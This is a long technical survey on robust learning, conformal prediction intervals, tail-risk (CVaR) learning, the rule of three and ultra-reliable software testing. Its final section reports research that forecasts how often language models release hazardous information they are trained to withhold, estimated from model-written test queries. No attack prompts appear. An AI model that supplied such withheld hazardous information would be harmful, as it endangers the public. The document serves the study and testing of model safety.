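If the score in the threshold example shifts by a random amount uniformly distributed between −0.02 and 0.02, then with $\rho=10\%$ the failures lie within 0.016 of the threshold instead of 0.02. Their share falls from 4% to 3.2%.

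Under this relaxation, the class that Montasser and colleagues built is no longer a counterexample, because a random alteration almost never hits a single special point. But Raman and colleagues changed the construction so that all models err on a common region containing exactly a fraction $\rho$ of the alterations near each patient, which the requirement permits. Each model also errs on a small region of its own near the patients in its subset, so its errors there exceed the limit. Therefore, for every $\rho$ below 1, there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper rule fails.

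Uniform convergence fails because the loss jumps suddenly at $\rho$. Raman and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp, so that the loss is the share of harmful alterations divided by $\rho$, capped at 1. Because that share is an average and the loss now changes gradually with it, uniform convergence holds for every class of finite VC dimension $d$, with a sample size of about $d/(\rho\varepsilon)^2$ up to logarithmic factors. Tightening $\rho$ from 10% to 1% requires about a hundred times as many records.

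The hospital can also keep the loss that jumps from 0 to 1 and compare its model with the best model under a stricter limit. Suppose it runs ERM with a limit of 5% harmful alterations but judges the result at 10%. A ramp that rises from 0 at 5% to 1 at 10% lies between the two losses, so uniform convergence for the ramp is enough to show that the chosen model does nearly as well at 10% as the best model does at 5%. Robust ERM against the worst alteration can fail to produce a model that resists every alteration, but by the same argument it yields one that resists most alterations, under any distribution of them, nearly as well as the best model resists all of them.

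How much data the milder goal saves depends on the class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives classes for which estimating the best achievable value takes on the order of $\log(1/\rho_0)/\varepsilon^2$ examples for full robustness, but only $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the model may fail on a share $\rho_0$ of alterations. The difference is a modest factor of about 14 when $\rho_0$ is one in a million.

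*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) turns the requirement into a training method that maximises a lower bound on the share of harmless alterations. When expanded, this bound is Markov's inequality applied to the average loss over random alterations. With cross-entropy, a misclassified input has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, so an average loss of 0.05 means that at most 7.2% of alterations cause an error. The method therefore still minimises an average. It draws mainly harmful alterations and corrects for this by weighting each one in proportion to $e^{-c\cdot\text{loss}}$. With $c=1$, two alterations with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 88% and 12%. This is the opposite of group DRO's weighting. In experiments, the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and the weights also helped when added to standard adversarial training.

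### Measured robustness

The error rate on held-out patients is an unbiased estimate of ordinary risk, but robust risk has no such estimate. A tester can only search for harmful alterations, and whatever the search misses counts as robustness. Uesato and colleagues retested several published defences with a stronger search:

| Defence | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the stronger search |
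|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser, ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Random transformations, ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% |

Adversarial training was the only one of these whose result survived, and Hanneke and Shaeiri still describe it as arguably the most successful approach in practice. It is known to suffer from *robust overfitting*, in which further training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training data while robustness on new data gets worse. It is not yet known whether voting over adversarially trained networks would reduce this.

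The broadest recent comparison is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 229 models from 13 training methods on seven image data sets. It measures accuracy on unaltered images, on the worst alterations that four standard searches find, and on random alterations. In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for random alterations did. This fits the theorem that robust ERM also protects against most alterations, although these networks are far too large for the theorem's sample sizes to be meaningful. Adversarial training also led to lower accuracy on unaltered images and a larger gap between training and test performance. The methods designed for random alterations did better on both measures but worse against worst-case alterations, so a hospital concerned only with instrument noise might reasonably prefer them.

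## Prediction intervals for the individual case

All the requirements so far apply to a model that gives one answer per patient. A doctor who wants to know how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure may find it more useful to have a range, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, and the probability that the true figure lies inside it. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns any model into one that outputs such ranges. Its guarantee holds for every distribution and any model class, however rich. But it holds only on average over patients, and extending it to each individual patient requires further assumptions.

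### The split recipe

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes split conformal prediction, a simple way to construct prediction intervals. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,999 patients who took a drug, and wants intervals that contain the true outcome 95% of the time.

1. Fit any model $\hat\mu$ to 1,000 of the records.
2. For each of the other $n=999$ patients, the *calibration* patients, compute the score $s_i=|y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)|$, which is the size of the model's error.
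3. Let $q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate. With $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 950th.
4. For a new patient with measurements $x$, output the interval from $\hat\mu(x)-q$ to $\hat\mu(x)+q$.

If the 950th smallest error is 8 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12, the interval runs from 4 to 20.

The proof requires only that the calibration patients and the new patient are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Since the model never saw any of these patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, if there are no ties. The interval contains the true outcome exactly when that rank is at most $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, so

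$$\Pr\big(y\in\hat C(x)\big)=\frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1}\ge1-\alpha$$

$\hat C(x)$ is the interval, and its *coverage* is the probability that it contains the outcome. In the example, the coverage is exactly 950/1,000, or 95%, without ties, and ties can only raise it.

The proof does not use uniform convergence, because the calibration records determine only the number $q$. A model that memorised its training records would have large errors on the calibration patients, so its intervals would be wide but would still have 95% coverage.

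The 95% also averages over the possible sets of calibration patients, and an unlucky set can give lower coverage. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) bounds this effect. For 999 calibration patients, its formula gives an upper bound of about 6.2% on the true miss rate, with 95% confidence. A simpler version based on Hoeffding's inequality gives 8.9%.

### Coverage is an average over patients

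If the intervals cover 95% of outcomes for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, the overall coverage is

$$0.8\times95\%+0.2\times70\%=90\%$$

A hospital promised 90% coverage would see nothing wrong in the overall figure. Barber and colleagues point out that a 95% guarantee even allows 0% coverage for patients under 25, if coverage for older patients is high enough to compensate.

The split recipe tends to produce such differences because it gives everyone an interval of the same width. Suppose the model predicts every patient's mean outcome perfectly, but outcomes vary three times as much in one half of patients as in the other, with normally distributed errors in both. At a 90% target, the intervals cover almost 100% of outcomes in the less variable half and only about 80% in the other. Adding more records does not close this gap, because $q$ settles at the value that produces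 it. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) illustrates the same effect for linear models fitted to data with uneven noise or a curved trend.

*Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (Barmandah, Bawazir et al., 2026) found that prediction intervals for the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, covered some groups of patients less well than others. Intervals based on the disagreement among five neural networks were meant to cover the true dose for 90% of patients, but did so for only 24.9% of the 1,207 in the test set. Conformal intervals covered it for 89.8%, but their coverage fell short of the target for every group labelled Black or African-American. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the group figures, so the size of each shortfall is uncertain.

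### Why no method can promise individual coverage

The doctor would prefer a guarantee for the patient in the room:

$$\Pr\big(y\in\hat C(x)\mid x\big)\ge1-\alpha\quad\text{for every }P\text{ and almost every }x$$

Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, that when inputs are continuous, no method can usefully guarantee coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at every input for every data distribution. Any method with this guarantee must output intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. In classification, it must include each possible label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so a 95% set for a yes-or-no diagnosis usually contains both answers.

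Vovk's argument for labels also works for numbers. Suppose that for patients in some region of inputs, the method's interval excludes some outcome, say a drop of 60 mmHg, in 6% of samples. Since inputs are continuous, we can shrink the region until its probability is one in ten million, and 99.9% of samples of 10,000 records then contain no one from it. Suppose a second population is identical except that everyone in the small region has a drop of exactly 60. Its samples almost always look like those from the first, so the method still excludes 60 at least 5.9% of the time. For patients in the region, each of these exclusions is a miss, so their miss rate exceeds the promised 5%.

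The interval must therefore include 60, like every other number, with probability at least 95% at almost every input. Its expected length is then at least 95% of the length of any range, however long, so it is infinite. Even if the hospital knew that every drop lies between 0 and 100 mmHg, the expected length would still be at least 95 mmHg.

A method can guarantee 95% coverage while ignoring the data, by outputting the whole number line with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the impossibility from the classical theory of hypothesis tests. It describes a conformal interval as the set of outcomes for which a test does not reject the hypothesis that the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable.

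The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur. If the hospital recorded only sex and age bracket, it could calibrate separately for each combination. Assumptions about the distribution also help. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if the outcome is a linear function of the measurements plus normal noise with the same spread for everyone, the textbook least-squares interval has exactly 95% coverage for every patient. Lei and Wasserman show that under milder smoothness conditions, individual coverage approaches the target as the number of records grows. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a lower bound on coverage at a chosen input, under conditions on how outcomes behave near that input.

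Even unlimited data would not be enough to tell a doctor how much better one patient would do with a drug than without it, because no record shows the same patient's outcome both ways. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) proves that, without further modelling assumptions, the expected length of intervals with guaranteed coverage for this difference must grow without limit as the sample grows.

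### Coverage for every large group

A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, including groups nobody has named. The hospital can achieve this by running the split recipe at 99.5%, since an overall miss rate of 0.5% means a miss rate of at most 5% in any group that large.

Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, essentially no method can do this with shorter intervals. They consider the intervals too wide, but how much width the stronger guarantee adds depends on the distribution of the errors. If the errors are normal with the same spread for everyone, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction and a 99.5% interval extends 2.81, so the intervals become 43% wider. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the intervals become ten times as wide.

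### Coverage for named groups

If the groups are defined in advance and do not overlap, the hospital can compute a separate $q$ from the calibration patients in each group. This works because a group with positive probability has its own calibration patients, whereas a single value of a continuous input does not.

Vovk tested this idea on a collection of 4,601 messages, some of them spam, with 999 messages for calibration and a target miss rate of 5%. The output for each message was a set of labels. Since the true label of a new message is unknown, his method compares each candidate label's score only with those of calibration messages that have that label. These are the average miss rates over eight random splits of the data:

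| Calibration | All messages | Legitimate email | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 5.75% | 3.64% | 9.06% |
| Separate for each label | 5.11% | 5.10% | 5.15% |

This approach works poorly for small groups. For 95% intervals, a group needs at least 19 calibration patients, because with fewer the interval is infinite. With exactly 19, $q$ is the largest of their errors. The true coverage in the group is then below 90% whenever all 19 errors fall within the smallest 90% of possible errors, which happens with probability $0.9^{19}$, or about 13.5%. Vovk suggests avoiding groups with fewer than about 100 calibration examples. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease, pooled intervals had too little coverage in subgroups with unusually many large errors, while separate calibration gave too little coverage in subgroups with few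 calibration patients.

Separate calibration can also require sensitive data such as ethnicity. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) adds that protecting the most difficult subgroup can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone. Its alternative method kept the average guarantee and reduced the differences in coverage between subgroups, with sets that were similar in size to those of existing methods or smaller.

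When groups overlap, a patient who is both over 90 and diabetic has two candidate values of $q$. Barber and colleagues use the largest value among all the patient's groups. They show that the resulting intervals are close to the best of this form if the VC dimension of the family of groups is far below $\delta n/\ln^2n$, where $\delta$ is the smallest group probability that the guarantee covers. They also prove that if the family shatters almost every set of $2n+2$ points, no method whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data can do better than the 99.5% approach. The VC dimension, which determines whether ERM can learn a class, therefore also helps determine which groups a hospital can cover with reasonably narrow intervals.

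Taking the largest value can make intervals wider than necessary. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) compares two valid methods for overlapping groups. One calibrates in each group and outputs the union of the resulting sets, while the other calibrates the final sets directly. Direct calibration can give smaller sets, but neither method is always better.

### Coverage under a family of reweightings

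Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, generalise from groups to weights. Individual coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(x)\big(\mathbf 1\{y\in\hat C(x)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0\quad\text{for every function }f$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If $f$ is never negative, the condition says that coverage is still $1-\alpha$ when each patient counts in proportion to $f(x)$. Taking $f=1$ gives the ordinary average, and an $f$ that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for that group. Gibbs and colleagues require the condition only for a chosen family of functions, such as all weighted sums of $d$ given ones.

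Their method replaces the single number $q$ with a function $g(x)$ from the same family, so the width of the interval can vary between patients. It chooses $g$ to minimise the average *pinball loss*, which for a score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$ is

$$\max\big\{\alpha\,(\theta-s),\ (1-\alpha)\,(s-\theta)\big\}$$

Raising $\theta$ slightly increases the loss at rate $\alpha$ for each score below it and reduces it at rate $1-\alpha$ for each score above it. These changes cancel when a share $\alpha$ of the scores lies above $\theta$. Moving $g$ slightly in the direction of $f$ instead weights each patient's contribution by $f(x)$, so at the minimum the weighted share of scores above $g$ is also $\alpha$, apart from scores that lie exactly on $g$. The method includes the new patient in this calculation, trying each possible outcome in turn. By exchangeability, the new patient's weighted miss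 rate is then the same as everyone else's.

For a finite collection $\mathcal G$ of groups, which may overlap, and scores with a continuous distribution, the result is

$$1-\alpha\le\Pr\big(y\in\hat C(x)\mid x\in G\big)\le1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\Pr(x\in G)}$$

With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration patients and a 95% target, coverage in a group that makes up 5% of patients lies between 95% and about 99%. A randomised version makes it exactly 95%. Both guarantees hold only on average over possible calibration samples. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that, for a given sample, the coverage error is with high probability at most on the order of one over the square root of the average number of examples per group. This is the best possible rate. The paper's method also allows groups that depend on the outcome.

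Gibbs and colleagues tested their method by predicting the violent crime rate in 1,994 communities. They used 650 for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, set a 90% coverage target, and averaged results over 200 random splits. The family included weights proportional to the share of residents who were Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. The method reached the target overall and under all four weightings, while the split recipe reached it only overall. The method's intervals still covered too little in older communities, which the family did not fully protect, but the method accurately estimated this shortfall from the calibration data.

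Larger families make the intervals wider. In a simulation, adding inputs unrelated to the outcome increased the average width without benefit. Once the family has as many dimensions as patients in the calculation, $g$ can match every score exactly, whatever outcome one tries for the new patient. The interval is then the whole number line, as the impossibility theorem suggests for such a rich family.

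Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, limit how unevenly misses are spread across patients without having to specify groups. Their method smooths the miss rate over nearby inputs and bounds a norm of the smoothed rate, such as its root mean square. An average miss rate of 10% allows a third of patients to be in neighbourhoods where the rate is 30%. If the root mean square is at most 10%, at most a ninth of patients can be in such neighbourhoods. The guarantee holds for every distribution with a finite sample, and in easy cases the intervals are about as wide as ordinary conformal ones. However, the smoothed rate is still an average over each neighbourhood, and the guarantee does not identify which patients are in the neighbourhoods with high miss rates.

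## The worst few per cent and failures too rare to test for

A hospital may not know in advance which patients a model will serve badly, but it can still protect them by setting a limit on the average loss among the 5% of patients who fare worst. This average is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 5%. At 100%, CVaR equals the ordinary risk, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the maximum loss.

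### The average over the worst cases

Suppose that mistakes by a dosing program add no days in hospital for 95% of patients, five days for 4% and thirty days for 1%. The average loss is half a day across all patients, ten days among the worst 5% and thirty days among the worst 1%. A program that lengthened every patient's stay by exactly half a day would have the same average loss, but its CVaR would be half a day at every level.

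A chance constraint limits how many patients may exceed a given loss, so losses of thirty and sixty days count the same if both exceed the limit. CVaR averages the losses of the worst-off patients, so the sixty-day loss counts for more. A limit on CVaR also implies a chance constraint, because if the worst 5% lose at most $c$ on average, then at most 5% of patients lose more than $c$.

Write $\tau$ for the share and $\rho_\tau(f)$ for the CVaR of a model $f$. The definition seems to require sorting the patients by loss, which is awkward in training because the order changes with the model. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that avoids this:

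$$\rho_\tau(f)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell(f(x),y)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a cutoff. A small increase in $\eta$ raises the first term at rate 1 and lowers the second at rate $\Pr(\ell>\eta)/\tau$. These changes cancel when a share $\tau$ of patients lies above the cutoff. The expression is then the cutoff plus the average excess over it among the worst patients, which is their average loss. In the example with $\tau=2\%$, the best cutoff is five days. Only the 1% who lose thirty days exceed it, by 25 days each, so the excess averaged across all patients is 0.25 days. Dividing by 0.02 gives 12.5 days, and adding the five-day cutoff gives a CVaR of 17.5 days. This matches the average loss among the worst 2%, half of whom lose thirty days and half five.

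For a fixed cutoff $\eta$, the expression is an average of an ordinary loss. A learner can therefore run ERM over $f$ and $\eta$ together, with one more parameter than usual. But the factor $1/\tau$ magnifies sampling error.

CVaR is also the highest average loss that any reweighting of the patients can produce, if no patient may count more than $1/\tau$ times as much as usual. Counting only the members of one group is such a reweighting if the group makes up at least a share $\tau$ of patients. The CVaR at 5% is therefore an upper bound on the average loss in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, including groups that nobody has named.

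With the 0–1 loss, CVaR adds nothing to the classical guarantee. If a model's risk $R$ is at most $\tau$, its CVaR is $R/\tau$, which is the same bound on a group's risk that the average alone gives. Ranking such models by CVaR therefore gives the same order as ranking them by risk. CVaR leads to a different choice only when some errors are worse than others.

### How few records bear on the tail

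The empirical CVaR of a sample of $n$ records is the average of the $n\tau$ largest losses. The other records affect the estimate only in that their losses lie below the cutoff. With 10,000 records and $\tau=0.1\%$, ten patients determine the estimate, and replacing one of them can change it by a tenth of the largest possible loss.

Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, works out what this means for learning. Take losses between 0 and 1. At the best cutoff, the average excess is at most $\tau$, so its variance is at most $\tau$ too. Averaged over $n$ records, the excess then has a typical error of about $\sqrt{\tau/n}$, and dividing by $\tau$ gives

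$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\tau}}$$

For a class of $M$ models, a union bound raises this to the order of $\sqrt{\ln(2M)/(n\tau)}$. These are the same formulas as for an ordinary average, with $n\tau$ in place of $n$. For 10,000 records, leaving out constant factors, they give these errors as a share of the largest possible loss:

| Average over | Records that matter | One fixed model | Best of a million models |
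|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 1% | 3.8% |
| Worst 5% | 500 | 4.5% | 17% |
| Worst 1% | 100 | 10% | 38% |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 32% | no guarantee |

No other method can do better by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Mansouri takes an ordinary learning problem about patients and adds people for whom every model has zero loss, until the original patients make up a share $\tau$ of the population. Any model's CVaR over the whole population equals its ordinary risk among the original patients. Only about $n\tau$ of the $n$ records come from those patients, so a method that learned CVaR from fewer records would also violate the known lower bounds for ordinary learning.

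The table assumes that losses have a ceiling, but a hospital stay or a financial loss may have none. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power $1+\lambda$ is finite, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A smaller $\lambda$ allows heavier tails. Apart from constants and logarithms, they prove matching upper and lower bounds of

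$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many records when $\lambda=1$, eight times as many when $\lambda=0.5$, and about 2,000 times as many when $\lambda=0.1$. Even with $\lambda=1$, moving from the worst 5% to the worst 0.5% takes a hundred times as many records for the same precision, compared with ten times as many for bounded losses.

Mulumudi and colleagues also show that one extreme record can change which model has the lowest empirical CVaR, even when another model is clearly the best on the true distribution. The probability of such a reversal falls only as a power of $n$. A hospital that chooses between two models by CVaR should therefore check whether removing a few records changes the choice.

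### When the records leave out the worst outcomes

All of this assumes that the hospital learns every patient's outcome. But a hospital may never hear about complications that another hospital treated, and a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the missing cases include the largest losses, more records of the same kind do not help.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are recorded for a quarter of a population. Half of the recorded outcomes are 0 and half are 1, and nothing else distinguishes one person from another. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so they have equal error rates on the records. If every missing outcome is 0, the first model's average loss over the worst half of the population is 0.25 and the second's is 1. If every missing outcome is 1, the losses swap. Even unlimited data of this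 kind would not show which model is safer.

The user can narrow the possibilities with an assumption about the missing cases. Mansouri limits the ratio of an outcome's odds among missing cases to its odds among recorded cases with the same characteristics. In the example, a limit of 2 means that between a third and two thirds of the missing outcomes are 1. Each model's CVaR then lies between 0.75 and 1, so the user still can't tell which model has the lower CVaR.

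In general, the limit on the odds gives an interval for CVaR, and every value in that interval is consistent with the records. In simulations with a limit of 2 and $\tau=25\%$, increasing the number of records from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the width of the certified range from 0.614 to 0.147. But 0.095 of the remaining width came from the missing outcomes, and more records would not have removed it.

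Recovering some of the missing outcomes reduces the ambiguity, particularly if the user looks for those that affect the tail most. Mansouri tested this by hiding some of the outcomes for loans whose repayment was known. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when the method selected them, compared with 16% when they were selected at random. These figures are for a fixed model and a fixed cutoff.

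The choice of population can also reverse a ranking of models. Of three models compared on approved loans, the one that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest loss in the worst 5% of cases. In estimates for all applicants, it had the highest. Those estimates are shaky, because 180,903 of the 390,644 applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum, and none of those below it had received a loan.

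The loan data also show that comparing models only on their tail losses can favour a worse model. With squared error as the loss, the fitted models had an average loss of about 0.135 and a CVaR at 5% of about 0.85. A forecast that gives every borrower a 50% chance of default has a loss of exactly 0.25 for everyone, so its CVaR is far better, but it is useless for deciding whom to lend to.

### No failures in *n* tests

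As $\tau$ shrinks, $n\tau$ eventually falls below one, and the sample probably contains no case from the tail. A tester who has seen no failures can then only put an upper bound on the failure rate.

Suppose that a system fails each test independently with probability $p$. The probability of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$, the same expression as for a sample that misses a bad region. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

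$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent trials produce no failures, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for medical trials with more than 30 participants, and warns that a trial with no adverse events does not show that a drug is harmless. For 30 participants, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

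Drug regulators also use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some of them look more common than they are. An effect that never appeared in a trial of 300 people gets an upper limit of 1%, even if its true rate is one in a million.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. Even a system ten times better than that, failing once in ten million uses, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those tests. After one failure in $n$ tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$, so the same claim would need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure.

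The rule also applies only to a system fixed before testing. It is the earlier bound $\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$ for a single model ($M=1$) with $\delta=0.05$, since $\ln 20\approx3$. If developers repair a fault found in testing, the repaired system is a new one, and strictly the count of tests starts again from zero.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers of aircraft software met this problem decades ago. A common target for civil airliners is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and they note that an aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, confirming the target takes three billion hours of operation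 without a failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion for a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten.

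These times depend on how fast the tests can run. If the same system made only one decision per day, and testers could run and check each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 1.3 years. A flight-control system makes ten or more decisions per second, which leaves almost no room to speed up the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini ask instead what an observer should believe after a clean test. They start from a prior distribution that represents almost complete ignorance of the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

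$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of lasting another $t_0$ hours is therefore one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, an observer can be 95% sure of only about the next 53. Someone who wants even odds of a billion further hours needs a billion hours of testing, or strong reasons for confidence from outside the test. An observer who has 1,000 hours of testing and wants even odds of a million hours must essentially believe in the million hours from the start.

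This argument treats the software as a black box and assumes that the test inputs resemble those in use, that the failure rate is constant, and that the tester recognises every wrong output. If the inputs are unrepresentative or the tester overlooks errors, a test with no observed failures is weaker evidence of reliability. Butler and Finelli add that even more testing is necessary if the failure rate changes over time. Prior knowledge could shorten the test, but an engineer would need a source for it.

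Debugging history is one possible source of evidence, since each repair should make the program more reliable, but the gains shrink because common faults show up early and rare ones remain. In data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures and 70 times after 130, so the mean time to failure grew more slowly than the testing time. Littlewood and Strigini also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The developers' record on earlier projects is another source. If we assume no prior knowledge of their success rate, ten successes in ten projects give a probability of only 11/12 that the next will succeed, even if the projects are comparable.

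Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each with a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per input, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is about $3\times10^{-12}$. Testers can verify the $10^{-6}$ rate for each version and, given independence, calculate the system's rate from it.

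Experiments have contradicted the independence assumption. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, much as several vision models failed on the same images. When joint failures are rare, testing is unlikely to reveal them. Suppose each version fails once in $10^5$ hours. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in $10^{10}$ hours, but suppose the pair actually does so once in $10^7$. A test lasting 100 years would then have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers who still assumed independence would overestimate the average time between joint failures by a factor of 1,000.

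Proofs about a program do not depend on sampling, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that such proofs apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or stop trying to confirm the original one by experiment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

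### Forecasting the worst query

Developers of language models can test far more easily than aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once. Three million test queries are feasible if a program can judge the answers. But a widely used model answers billions of queries a day, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean thousands of failures daily.

Tests of a language model can also measure more than whether it passes or fails. The model samples its answers at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a bad answer. Two queries may both get harmless answers in a test, although one would get a bad answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these probabilities on a small set of queries and use the highest ones to predict the highest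 probability in a much larger set.

The prediction relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Its central theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles down as the number of draws grows, it must take one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

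$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

where $p$ is a query's failure probability. The score rises with $p$. Far enough into the tail of such a distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Measure $p$ for each of $m$ test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each.
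3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed, where $n$ is the number of queries in deployment.
4. Convert that score back into a probability.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest $p$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% begins at a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

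To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of hazardous information that models are trained to withhold. In most experiments, $p$ was the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could compute directly without drawing samples. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from as few as 100 and at most 1,000. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that $-\ln p$ is log-normal. That baseline lets typical queries determine the shape of the tail. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

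| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the test had 900 queries and the deployment 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous error because it could lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

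An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses may not matter, because the probability of one exact sentence can be tiny, and mistaking $10^{-12}$ for $10^{-16}$ changes no decision. The average errors were below 0.02 when measured as plain differences in probability.

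In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained the key piece of hazardous information. The forecasts for the worst query were off by 0.17 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about when the worst probability would exceed one half. In separate experiments, models chose between two actions, one of them undesirable, under different developer instructions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no test case had yet reached a probability of one half, which is when a forecast is most useful, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18.

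### Measuring small probabilities

The forecasts need a failure probability for every test query, but the rule of three also limits how small a probability can be measured by sampling answers. If a query fails once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 500 answers will contain no failures about 95% of the time.

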